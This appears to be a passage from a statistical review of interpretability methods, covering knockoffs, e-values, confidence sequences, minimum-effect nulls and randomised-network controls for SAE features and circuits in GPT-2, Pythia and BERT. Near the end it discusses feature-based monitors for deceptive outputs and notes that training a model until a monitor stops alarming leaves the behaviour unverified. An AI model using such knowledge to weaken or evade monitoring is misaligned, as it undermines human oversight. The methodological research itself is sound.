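Enkhbayar describes the other 383 features as noise and concludes that 75 per cent of the features carry no relevant signal. But a real feature may go unselected for lack of evidence, and the paper's figures suggest that some did. W was positive for 332 features and negative for at most 180. Null features should split about evenly between positive and negative values, so the excess of at least 152 positive values suggests at least that many real features, with a standard error of up to about 19. The 129 selections should include only about 116 of them.

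The paper also interprets strongly negative values of W as a sign that features are "actively misleading". But null features have negative values half the time, and the method uses those values to estimate its errors.

Enkhbayar reports that W differs between selected and unselected features by 1.79 standard deviations, and presents this as evidence of a clear separation. But the features were selected on W, which guarantees a large gap. Selecting the top quarter of random normal numbers gives a gap of about 2.7 by the same formula. The reported accuracy of 77.4 per cent is on the training data, so it does not show that the features predict sentiment in new text.

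Knockoffs also need independent rows. Enkhbayar describes the 4,096 items as sentences, but the SST-2 training split consists largely of phrases cut from a smaller number of sentences. A phrase and the sentence that contains it can both appear as rows, usually with the same label, and a random draw of this size would include many such pairs. Keeping one item per original sentence would fix this.

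### Knockoffs for tokens and documents

Dependence between rows is a bigger problem when the rows are tokens. In the worked screen, each document has 500 tokens and the intraclass correlation is 0.02. If the features are uncorrelated with one another, each knockoff is pure noise, drawn independently for each token. Tokens in the same document are then correlated on the real feature but not on its knockoff, so the class difference for a null feature has a standard deviation 3.31 times that of its knockoff.

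If W compares the sizes of these two differences, it is positive for 81 per cent of null features instead of 50 per cent. Knockoff+ at q = 0.1 would then select nearly two-thirds of the features in an SAE where none are related to the label.

The solution is to average each feature over a document before constructing the knockoffs, so that each row is one document. The labelled documents may then be too few to estimate the covariance of thousands of features, but the estimate does not need labels. A researcher with 200 labelled documents can estimate the covariance by running the model on 100,000 unlabelled ones from the same source, provided the two sets have the same mix of classes.

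With enough documents, knockoffs can find more features than one-at-a-time tests because a joint model accounts for variation that would otherwise count as noise. Candès and colleagues used knockoffs to reanalyse a genetic study of Crohn's disease and made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. Knockoffs are a poor choice when a researcher expects fewer than 1/q real features, where q is the target false discovery rate.

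### E-values as bets

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one when the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payoff from a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. In that case, the probability of a payoff of $20 or more is at most 1/20, so an e-value of 20 is enough to reject a single hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

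Suppose a researcher ablates a feature and records each document's average change in loss. The null hypothesis is that the loss is equally likely to rise or fall, whatever happened in earlier documents. The researcher starts with 1, multiplies by 1.5 whenever the loss rises and by 0.5 whenever it falls. Under the null hypothesis the average factor is 1. If the loss rises in 18 of 20 documents, the e-value is

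$$1.5^{18}\times 0.5^{2} \approx 369$$

A one-sided test on the same counts gives a p-value of 0.0002, which looks like much stronger evidence but is valid only if the researcher decided in advance to use 20 documents. Someone who runs a test at the 0.05 level after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, rejects a true null hypothesis about 19 per cent of the time.

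The running product is an e-process, a sequence that gives a valid e-value whenever the researcher stops. For a true null hypothesis,

$$P\left(\sup_{t} E_t \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

so the researcher can check after every document and continue for as long as the budget lasts. The size of the bet can also change along the way, provided it depends only on earlier documents.

The factors in the product have to come from independent units. Suppose each document has two tokens whose losses always rise or fall together, and the researcher bets on each token separately. Each document then multiplies the total by 2.25 or 0.25, which averages 1.25 under the null. After 20 documents the expected value is about 87, but the expected value of an e-value under the null must be at most 1. Averaging the token factors within each document before multiplying across documents avoids this problem,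 because an average of e-values is always an e-value.

E-values also make it easier to combine evidence across experiments, as Wang and Ramdas (2020) describe in *False discovery rate control with e-values*. An e-value of 3 from one experiment is weak evidence, but a second laboratory can multiply it by the e-value from new data, even if the first result prompted the new experiment. P-values are hard to combine in that case.

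### The e-BH procedure

For many features, Wang and Ramdas propose e-BH. With m features and a target FDR of q, the analyst sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which

$$e_{[k]} \ge \frac{m}{qk}$$

where e₍ₖ₎ is the kth largest, then rejects the null hypothesis for the top k features. This is the same as running BH on the reciprocals 1/e, but it controls the FDR under any dependence between features.

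The proof is short, and *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) outlines it. If e-BH rejects R hypotheses, every rejected feature has an e-value of at least m/(qR). Each false rejection adds 1/R to the false share of the list, which is at most qe_j/m. Therefore

$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \mathrm{E}\left[\sum_{j\ \mathrm{null}} \frac{q\,e_j}{m}\right] \le q$$

The last step adds up expected values, and correlation does not affect the expected value of a sum.

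The proof only needs the null features' expected e-values to add up to at most m, so knockoffs are a special case of e-BH. If each selected feature gets the e-value m/(1 + N₋(t)) and every other feature gets zero, e-BH returns the knockoff+ list. This helps because knockoffs are random, and Enkhbayar used only one draw. An analyst can draw knockoffs many times, average each feature's e-values and apply e-BH to the averages. A feature then has to be selected in nearly every draw, unless the analyst runs the separate draws at a stricter level.

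Converting ordinary p-values into e-values usually loses evidence. One valid conversion in Wang and Ramdas is p^(−1/2) − 1. To reject 500 of 32,768 features at q = 0.05, e-BH needs e-values of at least 1,311. Under this conversion, that requires p-values below about 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is stricter than Bonferroni. More generally, *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH often has an FDR far below its target, which reduces power.

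Another way of converting p-values to e-values loses very little power. Before seeing the results, the analyst guesses the number of discoveries, k, then assigns an e-value of m/(qk) to every feature with a p-value of at most qk/m and zero to the rest. If at least k features pass this threshold, e-BH rejects the null hypothesis for all of them. If fewer pass, it rejects none.

With k = 250, this method would find about 266 of the 300 real features in the worked screen and 12 false ones, while BH would find 268 real and 14 false. It needs no assumption about how the features are correlated, but if the guess for k is too high, it finds no features.

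### Stopping with many features

A researcher who applies e-BH to e-processes can stop testing different features at different times. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, point out that the decision to stop testing one feature may depend on results for the others, so each bet has to be fair given the whole history of the experiment. If the documents are independent, the researcher can meet this requirement by processing them in the same order for every feature and betting only on documents still to come.

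The second complication is that more data can undo a discovery. With two features and q = 0.05, e-BH rejects both null hypotheses if both e-values are at least 20. Suppose the first e-value reaches 25 and then falls to 15, while the second rises to 25. e-BH then rejects neither, although it would have rejected both if data collection for the first feature had stopped when its e-value was 25.

Using each feature's highest e-value so far can raise the FDR above its target when testing several features, although it is valid for a single hypothesis. Tavyrikov and colleagues constructed an example where the FDR reaches about 1.08 times its target. Replacing each peak E with √E − 1 restores FDR control but reduces a peak of 400 to 19.

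### Khera's ablation tests

Khera's poster at a July 2026 workshop, *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, tests whether features are necessary for a model's behaviour. Khera ran GPT-2 small with and without each feature, built an e-process from the paired results and applied e-BH. On the name-completion task that Moghadasi and Ghaderi studied, this method selected 6 of 89 candidate features at the 0.05 level. Knockoffs with a normal distribution selected none on the same data.

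The comparison may not be evidence about power. Knockoff+ must select either no features or at least 20 at a level of 0.05, and at least ten at 0.1, so it could not have returned a list of six at either level. Khera's abstract doesn't give the knockoff variant or its level. E-BH has no such minimum. At 0.05, it rejects six of 89 hypotheses if the sixth-largest e-value is at least 297. Knockoffs and ablations also test different hypotheses, because knockoffs measure association and ablations measure an effect.

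Five of the six features had published interpretations that fit the task. Counting how many of the other 83 also fit would show whether that is unusual. Khera also ran ten simulations with known answers and found no false discoveries, but that result is compatible with a 26 per cent chance of a false discovery per run. The proof behind e-BH is therefore better evidence of error control than the simulations.

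That proof requires valid e-values. Prompts for this task usually come from sentence templates, so for a claim about new wordings, each step of the e-process should use either one prompt from a new template or the average result over all the prompts from one template.

### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Many studies estimate how much of a behaviour a circuit explains, which calls for an interval instead of a test. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that stay valid when the researcher keeps checking the results. The method applies to any score between 0 and 1, averaged over stated distributions of inputs and interventions.

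For circuits in GPT-2 small, the score measures recovery. The researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt, copies in the circuit's activations from a clean prompt, and computes

$$\Delta = \frac{g_{\mathrm{patched}} - g_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}{g_{\mathrm{clean}} - g_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

where g is the model's preference for the correct name. Values below 0 count as 0 and values above 1 count as 1. The average of these clipped ratios differs from a circuit's faithfulness, which is a ratio of averages, so an interval for one does not apply to the other.

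A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true mean with a probability of, say, 95 per cent. The simplest version assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1. After 2,000 prompts, its margin of error is plus or minus 0.070, compared with plus or minus 0.030 for the same type of interval with a sample size fixed in advance.

A tighter version treats every possible mean μ as a null hypothesis and bets against it:

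$$K_n(\mu) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(1+\lambda_t\,(Y_t-\mu)\bigr)$$

Here Y_t is the score on prompt t, and λ_t is a bet that depends only on earlier scores. The interval contains every μ whose total is below 20. When scores vary little, the totals for wrong values of μ quickly reach 20, so the interval excludes them. After 2,000 prompts, the betting intervals for the GPT-2 circuits were about ±0.005.

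Asiaee tested five circuits with between 3 and 13 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Average recovery ranged from 0.959 to 0.972. For the largest circuit, the betting method took 102 prompts to establish a recovery of at least 0.90 and 357 to establish 0.95. The simple method needed 1,875 prompts for 0.90 and had not established 0.95 after 2,000. The three-head circuit reached 0.90 after 110 prompts, so it is enough for most of the recovery on this measure.

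The method also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. A fixed share of the interventions still comes from the original distribution, and weights correct the average for the rest. In experiments on a small image classifier, sampling that learned from earlier failures needed more samples than ordinary random sampling. The median rose from 88 to 118 for showing that one simplified version of the network fell below a fidelity of 0.70, and from 1,217 to 3,800 for showing that another version exceeded 0.90.

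The choice of interventions affected the results much more. One simplified network had a fidelity of 0.99 when each internal unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped between two images, but 0.69 when the chance was 50 per cent. A confidence sequence is valid only for the distribution of interventions that the researcher stated.

In 500 runs with frequent checking, the 95 per cent betting intervals contained the true value 96.6 per cent of the time. The inputs in these runs were independent, as the method assumes. For clustered prompts, a researcher can average the scores within each document or template, since an average of scores between 0 and 1 also lies between 0 and 1.

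This can leave too few units. Asiaee limits λ to 0.5, so each unit can multiply the e-value against a mean of 0.90 by at most 1.05. Even if every unit scores perfectly, an e-value of 20 requires at least 62 units. A study with ten templates therefore could not establish a recovery of 0.90 for new templates, however many prompts it used.

### Saving ablations with e-values

In an ordinary feature screen, one run of the model records every feature, so stopping early for some features saves almost no compute, and BH on document averages is the simpler choice. Ablations need a separate run for every feature and document, so using e-values to stop early can greatly reduce the compute required.

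Suppose 60 of 1,000 candidate features have a real effect, and the average effect of each is half its standard deviation across documents. With BH at 5 per cent, finding 80 per cent of them takes about 53 documents per feature, or 53,000 ablations. If the researcher computes e-values only once, at a fixed sample size, the same power takes about 78 documents per feature.

Now suppose the researcher updates the e-values after every document and stops testing a feature when its e-value reaches 400 or falls to 0.05. An e-value of 400 is enough for e-BH if 50 features reach it. The real features take about 50 documents on average and the null features about 26, for a total of about 27,000 ablations, half as many as with BH. The method finds at least 95 per cent of the real features on average.

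These figures assume that effects are normally distributed with a known standard deviation and that the bets are designed for the true effect size. If the true effect is half as large as the researcher guessed, a typical e-value does not grow. Bets that adapt to earlier documents, like those in Asiaee's confidence sequences, protect against a bad guess but need more documents than bets designed for the true effect size.

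## Choosing a null hypothesis that matters

A feature screen can use independent documents, valid p-values and a strict correction, and still produce unimportant discoveries. Most of the tests so far test the null hypothesis that a difference is exactly zero. With enough data, they nearly always reject it, because most features are at least faintly associated with most labels.

Suppose a researcher screens 32,768 features for deception using 100,000 documents, half of them deceptive. With a Bonferroni correction, the screen has 80 per cent power to detect a difference in mean activation of only 0.036 between-document standard deviations. If activations are normally distributed, a feature with that difference is higher on a random deceptive document than on a random honest one 51 per cent of the time. A monitor that used this feature and flagged 5 per cent of honest documents would catch 5.4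 per cent of deceptive ones. The researcher would be right to reject the null hypothesis of zero difference, but the feature would be too weak to be useful.

### Entangled features in large samples

Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello (2025), in *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce*, examine this problem in randomised trials where researchers record images or videos and don't know in advance what the treatment will change. They run the recordings through a pretrained model and an SAE, then test every feature for a difference between treated and untreated subjects. If the treatment changes outcome k by τ_k, its effect on feature j is

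$$\theta_j = \sum_k \tau_k\, v_{kj}$$

where v_kj measures how strongly feature j responds to outcome k. In an ideal SAE, each outcome would have one feature of its own. In a real one, features that mainly respond to something else also respond slightly to the outcome, which Mencattini and colleagues call entanglement.

Their theorem shows that as the number of subjects n grows, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis for every feature with an effect of at least ε approaches 1, however small ε is and with or without a Bonferroni correction. The t-statistic for feature j is centred on √n θ_j/σ, where θ_j is the effect and σ sets the scale of the noise, so it grows with the sample. But the Bonferroni cutoff is roughly √(2 ln m), which depends only on the number of features m. A second theorem gives the same result when the sample is fixed and the treatment effect grows.

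A simulation illustrates this with a treatment that raises a single outcome by τ. One feature equals the outcome, and every other feature is random noise plus 1 per cent of the outcome. As either the sample size or τ increased, the tests flagged all the features entangled with the outcome.

If τ were one standard deviation and there were 32,768 features, each entangled feature would have an 80 per cent chance of remaining significant after Bonferroni correction in a sample of about 1.3 million. If τ were ten times as large, a sample of 12,800 would be enough. A text corpus can easily have a million documents, far more than the number of participants in most clinical trials.

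### Neural Effect Search

Mencattini and colleagues propose a procedure that tries to return one feature per outcome:

1. Test every remaining feature, with a Bonferroni correction for the number remaining.
2. Among the significant features, select the one with the largest estimated effect.
3. Divide the subjects into groups with similar activations on the selected features, and compare treated with untreated subjects only within these groups.
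4. Repeat until no remaining feature is significant.

The comparison within groups is meant to remove whatever the other features share with those already selected. Simulated trials used labelled photographs of celebrities, with a treatment that affected two attributes. Ordinary tests found both effects but also selected more and more entangled features as the sample grew. Neural Effect Search avoided most of these. When each method had to return exactly two features, the ordinary rankings usually picked one for the stronger effect and then another feature entangled with it, missing the weaker effect. With only 30 subjects or a very small effect, entanglement was not a problem, and simpler methods could be preferable.

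The proof that the search finds the right features relies on strong assumptions. Each outcome must have a feature that responds more to it than to any other outcome, and one of these features must show the largest effect by a clear margin. Near-copies of a feature in an SAE violate the margin assumption, although selecting the wrong copy does little harm.

A more serious assumption is that grouping subjects by a selected feature removes everything that feature's outcome contributed to the other features. Suppose the feature measures the outcome with noise whose variance is a quarter of the outcome's. Among subjects with the same activation, treated ones still have a higher outcome, by 20 per cent of the full effect. In this case the search only postpones the problem, because the entangled features become significant again in a sample about 25 times as large.

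Mencattini and colleagues also applied the search to 44 videos of ants from an ecology experiment. It returned two of 4,608 features. One tracked grooming, and earlier analyses had found that the treatment affected it. The other tracked a coloured mark in the background of some batches of videos, which happened to correlate with the treatment.

Mencattini and colleagues left out the Bonferroni correction because the sample was so small. Without it, about 230 of the remaining features should have passed by chance in the last round at the usual 5 per cent level, but none did. The search probably stopped because too few videos were left in each group, so the fact that it stopped is weak evidence that there were only two effects. They recommend the method only as "a rescue system for hypotheses they may have missed".

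### Minimum-effect nulls

A simpler remedy is to choose the smallest difference that would matter, δ, and test the null hypothesis

$$H_0: |\theta_j| \le \delta$$

For an estimate θ̂ larger than δ in absolute value, the p-value is the probability of an estimate at least that large when the true difference is exactly δ:

$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\hat\theta|-\delta}{\mathrm{SE}}\right) + \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\hat\theta|+\delta}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)$$

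Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the second term is usually negligible. The analyst can apply Bonferroni or BH to these p-values as before. For 32,768 features and equal classes, the smallest estimates that pass Bonferroni, in between-document standard deviations, are as follows.

| Documents | Null: exactly zero | Null: at most 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
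| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

As the number of documents grows, the estimate needed to reject the ordinary null shrinks towards zero, while the estimate needed to reject the minimum-effect null shrinks towards 0.2. More data therefore make the minimum-effect test more precise, but the estimate must still exceed 0.2.

Testing against zero and then discarding estimates below δ is not equivalent to a minimum-effect test. A feature whose true difference is just under δ has nearly an even chance of an estimate above δ, so if thousands of features are in that position, close to half will pass. The minimum-effect test limits these errors just as an ordinary test limits false positives.

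The stricter null reduces power in small samples. In the worked screen, the 300 real features differed by about two-thirds of the between-document standard deviation, and the Bonferroni correction detected 146 of them. With δ = 0.2 it would detect about 28. Reaching 80 per cent power would then take about 540 documents instead of 280.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) has an example from outside language models of a threshold that prevents false positives but also misses real effects. One of its procedures infers that a physical process has an unseen product only when the gap between measured inputs and outputs exceeds 6 per cent of the input, which is three times the measurement noise. This rule correctly ignored instruments that were miscalibrated by 2.5 and 5 per cent, but it also missed real unseen products of the same sizes, although these were 16 and 31 standard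 errors from zero.

The researcher has to choose δ before seeing the results and should base it on the intended use. To catch half of all deceptive documents while flagging 5 per cent of honest ones, a monitor needs a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, if activations are normal with equal spread. A researcher who only wants candidates for ablation could reasonably choose 0.2.

A fixed δ does not exclude entangled features when the main effect is very large. In Mencattini and colleagues' simulation, an effect of 30 standard deviations would give every entangled feature a difference of 0.3. Setting δ to a fraction of the largest effect would exclude these features, but also real effects much weaker than the largest.

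### Tests against randomised networks

Even a large difference may have nothing to do with what the model learned. In the dead-salmon demonstration, a probe could predict sentiment from an untrained BERT, so comparing a probe's accuracy with random guessing can't show that training created the information.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses randomised networks as the null instead of random guessing. The researcher builds B copies of the network with random weights, repeats the whole analysis on each and records the same statistic, such as probe accuracy. The p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), where k is the number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. This is the same formula as in a permutation test, with random networks in place of shuffled labels.

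If the trained network were another draw from the same distribution as the B random networks, its statistic would be equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, so the test is valid for any B. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 with 20 random networks and 0.0099 with 100. Reaching significance at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction over twelve layers requires at least 239 random networks.

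The paper applied this test to three probing tasks, using 100 randomised networks for each. For sentiment, it trained a probe at each layer of BERT on 1,000 film-review sentences. The probes all beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomised models. Later layers showed a larger advantage, so the result doesn't prove that BERT learns nothing about sentiment.

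For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the randomised networks. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it can be inferred from the word itself and survives a pass through random layers.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's representations of their names. Here the randomised networks kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in location, which fell to about 38 per cent after the random layers. The final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the randomised networks, so the model adds geographical structure beyond what its embeddings hold, but the improvement over the embeddings alone was slight.

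All the networks in such a test process the same texts, so the p-value describes variation between random networks, not between samples of text. A claim about new sentences still needs a standard error computed across sentences or documents. Rejecting this null shows only that the trained network differs from random ones in some way that affects the probe, and training on a different task might have produced the same advantage.

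This test can't easily assess one SAE feature at a time, because an SAE trained on a randomised network learns its own features, which don't match up by index with those of the original SAE. The researcher can instead compare a summary of the whole screen between the two networks, such as the largest association or the number of discoveries.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison for SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on three kinds of untrained counterpart. The first kind had random weights throughout, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. The second kept the trained embeddings and had random weights elsewhere. The third used the original weights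 from before training.

Heap and colleagues then estimated how well people could understand the features. A large language model wrote an explanation of each feature from texts that activated it. They then gave the model texts with some tokens marked, and it used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. They scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE.

Scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but random networks scored lower in the smallest. The scores fell almost to chance only in another control, where each occurrence of a word received a fresh random embedding, so the input had no stable connection with the text.

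High scores are therefore compatible with features that a network never learned. But Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks differed in how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens. A feature that responds only to the word "bank" is easy to explain even if the network has learned nothing about banks. The control with random embeddings had consistently high spread, so spread alone does not measure learning.

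### Rotated and shuffled controls

A control is informative only if the statistic can change when the claim is false. *Null Controls* demonstrates this with linear maps from one Pythia model's activations to another's. It accepted a map if the map predicted more than half the variance on new text, or if the two sets of activations scored above 0.5 on linear centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of similarity between networks.

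Applying a random rotation to the map destroyed its predictions, with R² falling from a median of 0.82 to −0.96. The similarity score remained 0.61 because it compares the two sets of activations and doesn't use the map. The criterion accepted 12 of 20 false maps of several kinds. The researchers then perturbed one model, used the map to transfer the perturbation to the other model, and compared the changes in output. This test rejected all 20 false maps and accepted all four genuine ones.

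Rotating all of a layer's activations is useless as a control for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can learn rotated weights and predict exactly as well as before. Rotation does test claims about particular directions, such as the claim that an SAE's features match a concept better than random directions do.

The following table lists what each control can exclude.

| Control | What it removes | If the real result is clearly better, the explanation is not | Explanations that remain |
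|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled between documents | Link between labels and texts | Chance or overfitting | Word differences and confounders |
| Random weights throughout | Everything the network learned | Architecture and word identity alone | Learning unrelated to the claim |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Learning after the embeddings | Information already in the embeddings | Later learning unrelated to the claim |
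| Fresh random embedding for each token | Stable link between words and activations | Scores that are high even for noise | Features for single words |
| Randomly rotated directions | Match between features and concepts | Any direction working equally well | Association without an effect on behaviour |

Label shuffling and random-weight networks complement each other. In a sentiment screen, a feature for "awful" would easily score higher than it does with shuffled labels, but it might not score higher than features from a random-weight network. Most screens should start with label shuffling because it requires no further runs of the model. Researchers who claim that a model has learned a concept also need to compare it with random-weight networks.

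### Enriched features under ablation

None of these controls tests whether the model uses a feature. *Null Controls* examined this by training SAEs on two layers of Pythia-160M and two of Pythia-410M. It defined each feature's concept as the next token most enriched, relative to its usual frequency, when the feature was active. It accepted a feature if this enrichment was more than fourfold.

They tried this criterion on four null features in each SAE: a random direction, a real feature's direction with its coordinates scrambled, a noisy version of a real feature, and a feature that was almost never active. The criterion rejected all 16. This was an easy test, as the paper acknowledges. None of the null features had an enrichment above 1.2, while the real features used to make the noisy versions had enrichments of 137 to 187.

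The researchers then took the 150 most enriched features from each SAE and ablated them on articles that they had not used to train the SAE or to choose the concepts. For each feature they computed

$$S_f = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\mathrm{SE}\!\left[\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}\right]}$$

where ΔL_C is the increase in the model's prediction loss at places where the next token is the concept, and ΔL_¬C is the increase everywhere else. A feature counted as supported if S_f exceeded 1.96 and ΔL_C was positive. Each feature had up to three matched controls from the same SAE, with similar activity but different concepts, which the researchers tested on the original feature's concept.

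Ablation supported 45% of the 405 features with enough data and a matched control, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The 95% interval for the difference, which allows for features that share a concept, was 29 to 58 percentage points. Enrichment is therefore evidence about a feature's effect, but more than half of these strongly enriched features failed the ablation test.

The threshold of 1.96 is not corrected for 405 tests, but this hardly matters for the overall comparison, because 183 features passed and only about 10 would pass by chance if no feature had any effect. BH at 5 per cent would probably keep nearly all of the 183. The 1.96 threshold would be too lenient for a claim about one feature picked from the list.

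The control rate is 0.5 per cent, below the 2.5 per cent expected by chance, because the paper combined each feature's controls by majority vote. Using only the first control for each feature gives 2 per cent, close to the rate expected by chance.

The choice of standard error probably matters more. In the first version of the experiment, the researchers computed it over tokens, and 7 per cent of controls passed. They later computed one contrast per sequence and based the standard error on those contrasts, and 2 per cent passed. This drop would be expected if the token-level standard errors were too small, but the researchers changed the definition of a concept and the ablation at the same time.

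Sequences may still be too small a unit, because several can come from one article and concepts tend to cluster in articles. One concept, the "send" in "Townsend", occurred 140 times in the data used to choose concepts, all within a single article. For a claim about new articles, the standard error should be computed over articles.

Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it. To measure the test's sensitivity, the researchers used the model's gradients to calculate directions that should strongly affect each concept, then ablated them. The test detected 90 per cent of these directions in Pythia-160M but only 7 per cent in one layer of Pythia-410M, where most of the ablations harmed other predictions more than those related to the concept. The test is therefore best validated in Pythia-160M, where 40 per cent of enriched features and no controls passed.

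A different intervention also gave a different result. Activating features where they are normally inactive supported 65 per cent of them, and 30 per cent were supported by neither intervention. This second test had no matched controls.

The researchers fixed their main measure and analysis plan before the first run but made several changes after seeing its result. The 45 per cent figure would fall to 31 per cent if features with too few occurrences of their concept were counted as unsupported. The gap between enriched features and controls is large enough to remain under any of these choices, but the exact percentage depends on them.

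### Why activations don't determine the effect of an ablation

Guo and colleagues prove that collecting more data does not always close this gap between association and effect. Suppose two features always have equal activations, and the model's output depends only on the second. A probe on the first feature predicts the output perfectly, but changing only that feature has no effect on the output. No amount of ordinary text would reveal this, because the two activations never differ.

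Their general argument works in the same way. Let F(x) be the model's output when its activations are x, and let V contain all the directions in which activations vary over the observed prompts. Take any direction ζ at right angles to V, pick one observed activation x₁ and define another function:

$$\tilde F(x) = F(x) + \zeta^{\top}(x - x_1)$$

On every observed prompt, x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and the two functions agree. Every correlation, significance test and probe coefficient is therefore the same for both. But if an intervention moves the activations by an average of u, its average effect differs between the functions by uᵀζ. If u has any component outside V, a suitable ζ can give this difference any size and sign, so the activation data are compatible with any average effect.

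A steering edit adds a feature's direction to the activations. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, about 99.9 per cent of a typical edit lay outside V. This was almost inevitable because each group had at most eleven prompts and each token had at least 768 activations. A larger sample might cover every direction, and this argument would then no longer apply. A probe on one feature could still mislead, because it attributes to that feature the effects of everything correlated with it.

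Researchers with access to the model can avoid the problem, because they know F and can compute its gradient. Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of an intervention as

$$\alpha = \mathrm{E}\bigl[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\bigr]$$

where H is the activations on a prompt and Δ(H) is the change that the intervention makes to them. This takes one backward pass through the model for each prompt.

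The probe predicted the direction of an ablation's effect with 17 to 35 per cent accuracy, against 91 to 97 per cent for the gradient. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, so accuracy below the 50 per cent expected from coin-tossing doesn't mean that the probe usually predicted the opposite direction. Their probe read only the last token of each prompt, so it predicted no effect from ablating the many features that were active only on earlier tokens.

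Steering at the last token is a fairer comparison because the probe reads that position. With steps as large as each feature's maximum activation, the probe coefficient had the right sign for 65 to 83 per cent of the features selected by the association-based method, and the gradient had the right sign for 95 to 98 per cent. The probe therefore carries some information about the direction of an effect, but its estimates of size were much worse. For features chosen for their large coefficients, the coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times the effect of a small steering step.

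The gradient also has limits because it describes small changes. With steps of five times the maximum activation, its estimate was off by more than half for most of the features selected by association. Measuring the effect of a large intervention requires running it, as Khera did with ablations.

### When association is enough

Some uses of a feature don't depend on its effects. For example, a company that wants to flag deceptive answers needs a feature that is active on them and inactive on honest ones. If the feature does this reliably on new documents, the company can use it for monitoring even if ablating it wouldn't change the model's behaviour, or if a random network would contain an equally good feature.

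The papers that criticise the use of association still accept it for some purposes. Guo and colleagues write that discovery statistics remain useful for finding candidates, and object only to drawing conclusions about interventions from them. *The Dead Salmons* treats description as a legitimate aim that needs only observational data, and its framework exempts exploratory work that generates hypotheses.

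This is a good defence of studies that claim only an association, but those studies still need a null hypothesis that fits their purpose. For a monitor, a sensible null is that the feature performs no better on new documents than a simple alternative, such as a classifier that takes the words as input. A null of no association is too easy to reject. For a catalogue of what distinguishes two sets of texts, a minimum-effect null excludes differences too small for a reader to care about.

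The defence also holds only while the association holds. Most of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's features for GPT-2's failures appeared to track prompts about "the keys", so a monitor built on them might work on similar prompts and fail on others. If developers then suppress a monitored feature, or train the model until the monitor stops raising alarms, they intervene on the model, and the original association is no longer evidence that the behaviour has gone away.

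## How published findings hold up under stricter analysis

Nobody appears to have reanalysed a sample of published interpretability claims with clustered standard errors and false discovery rate control, so the share that would hold up is unknown. Enkhbayar's figure of about 25 per cent covers only the most active features of one SAE in one knockoff test on one task, so it can't be used to estimate that share.

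Two audits have examined how papers word their claims. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. For example, it counted a claim as too strong if it said that a model "encodes" information found by a probe. Language models annotated the claims, with only moderate agreement, and labelled 53.5 per cent as using stronger language than the method supports. The 95% interval was 44 to 63 per cent when resampling whole papers, but would be about 46 to 61 if the claims were treated as independent. The figure drops to 47 per cent if phrases such as "the circuit" count as naming conventions. Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

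Lin and Liu (2026) reviewed ten prominent papers, including early work on circuits and SAEs, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. None of the ten had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal conclusions. Five used a measure such as faithfulness to support causal claims without stating the further assumptions this requires.

Neither audit checked standard errors, and a carefully worded claim can still rest on an incorrect standard error. More direct evidence comes from studies that repeated an analysis with different data or a different method.

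### Circuits rebuilt from resampled prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, making a verb agree with its subject, and predicting a year later than a given one. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and ran the whole search again on each. They then compared the circuits' edges, the connections between components, using the Jaccard index:

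$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index J of two circuits is the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. Its mean over all models and tasks was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their edges, so at this mean they would share about 72 per cent.

An overlap of 0.56 between circuits is compatible with a stable core of edges that appear in all of them. Suppose 44 edges appear in every circuit and another 112 each appear half the time. A typical circuit then has 100 edges, and two circuits typically share 72, which gives an overlap of 0.56. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a few borderline edges may explain some of the variation, and that weighting edges by importance when measuring overlap might reveal a stable core.

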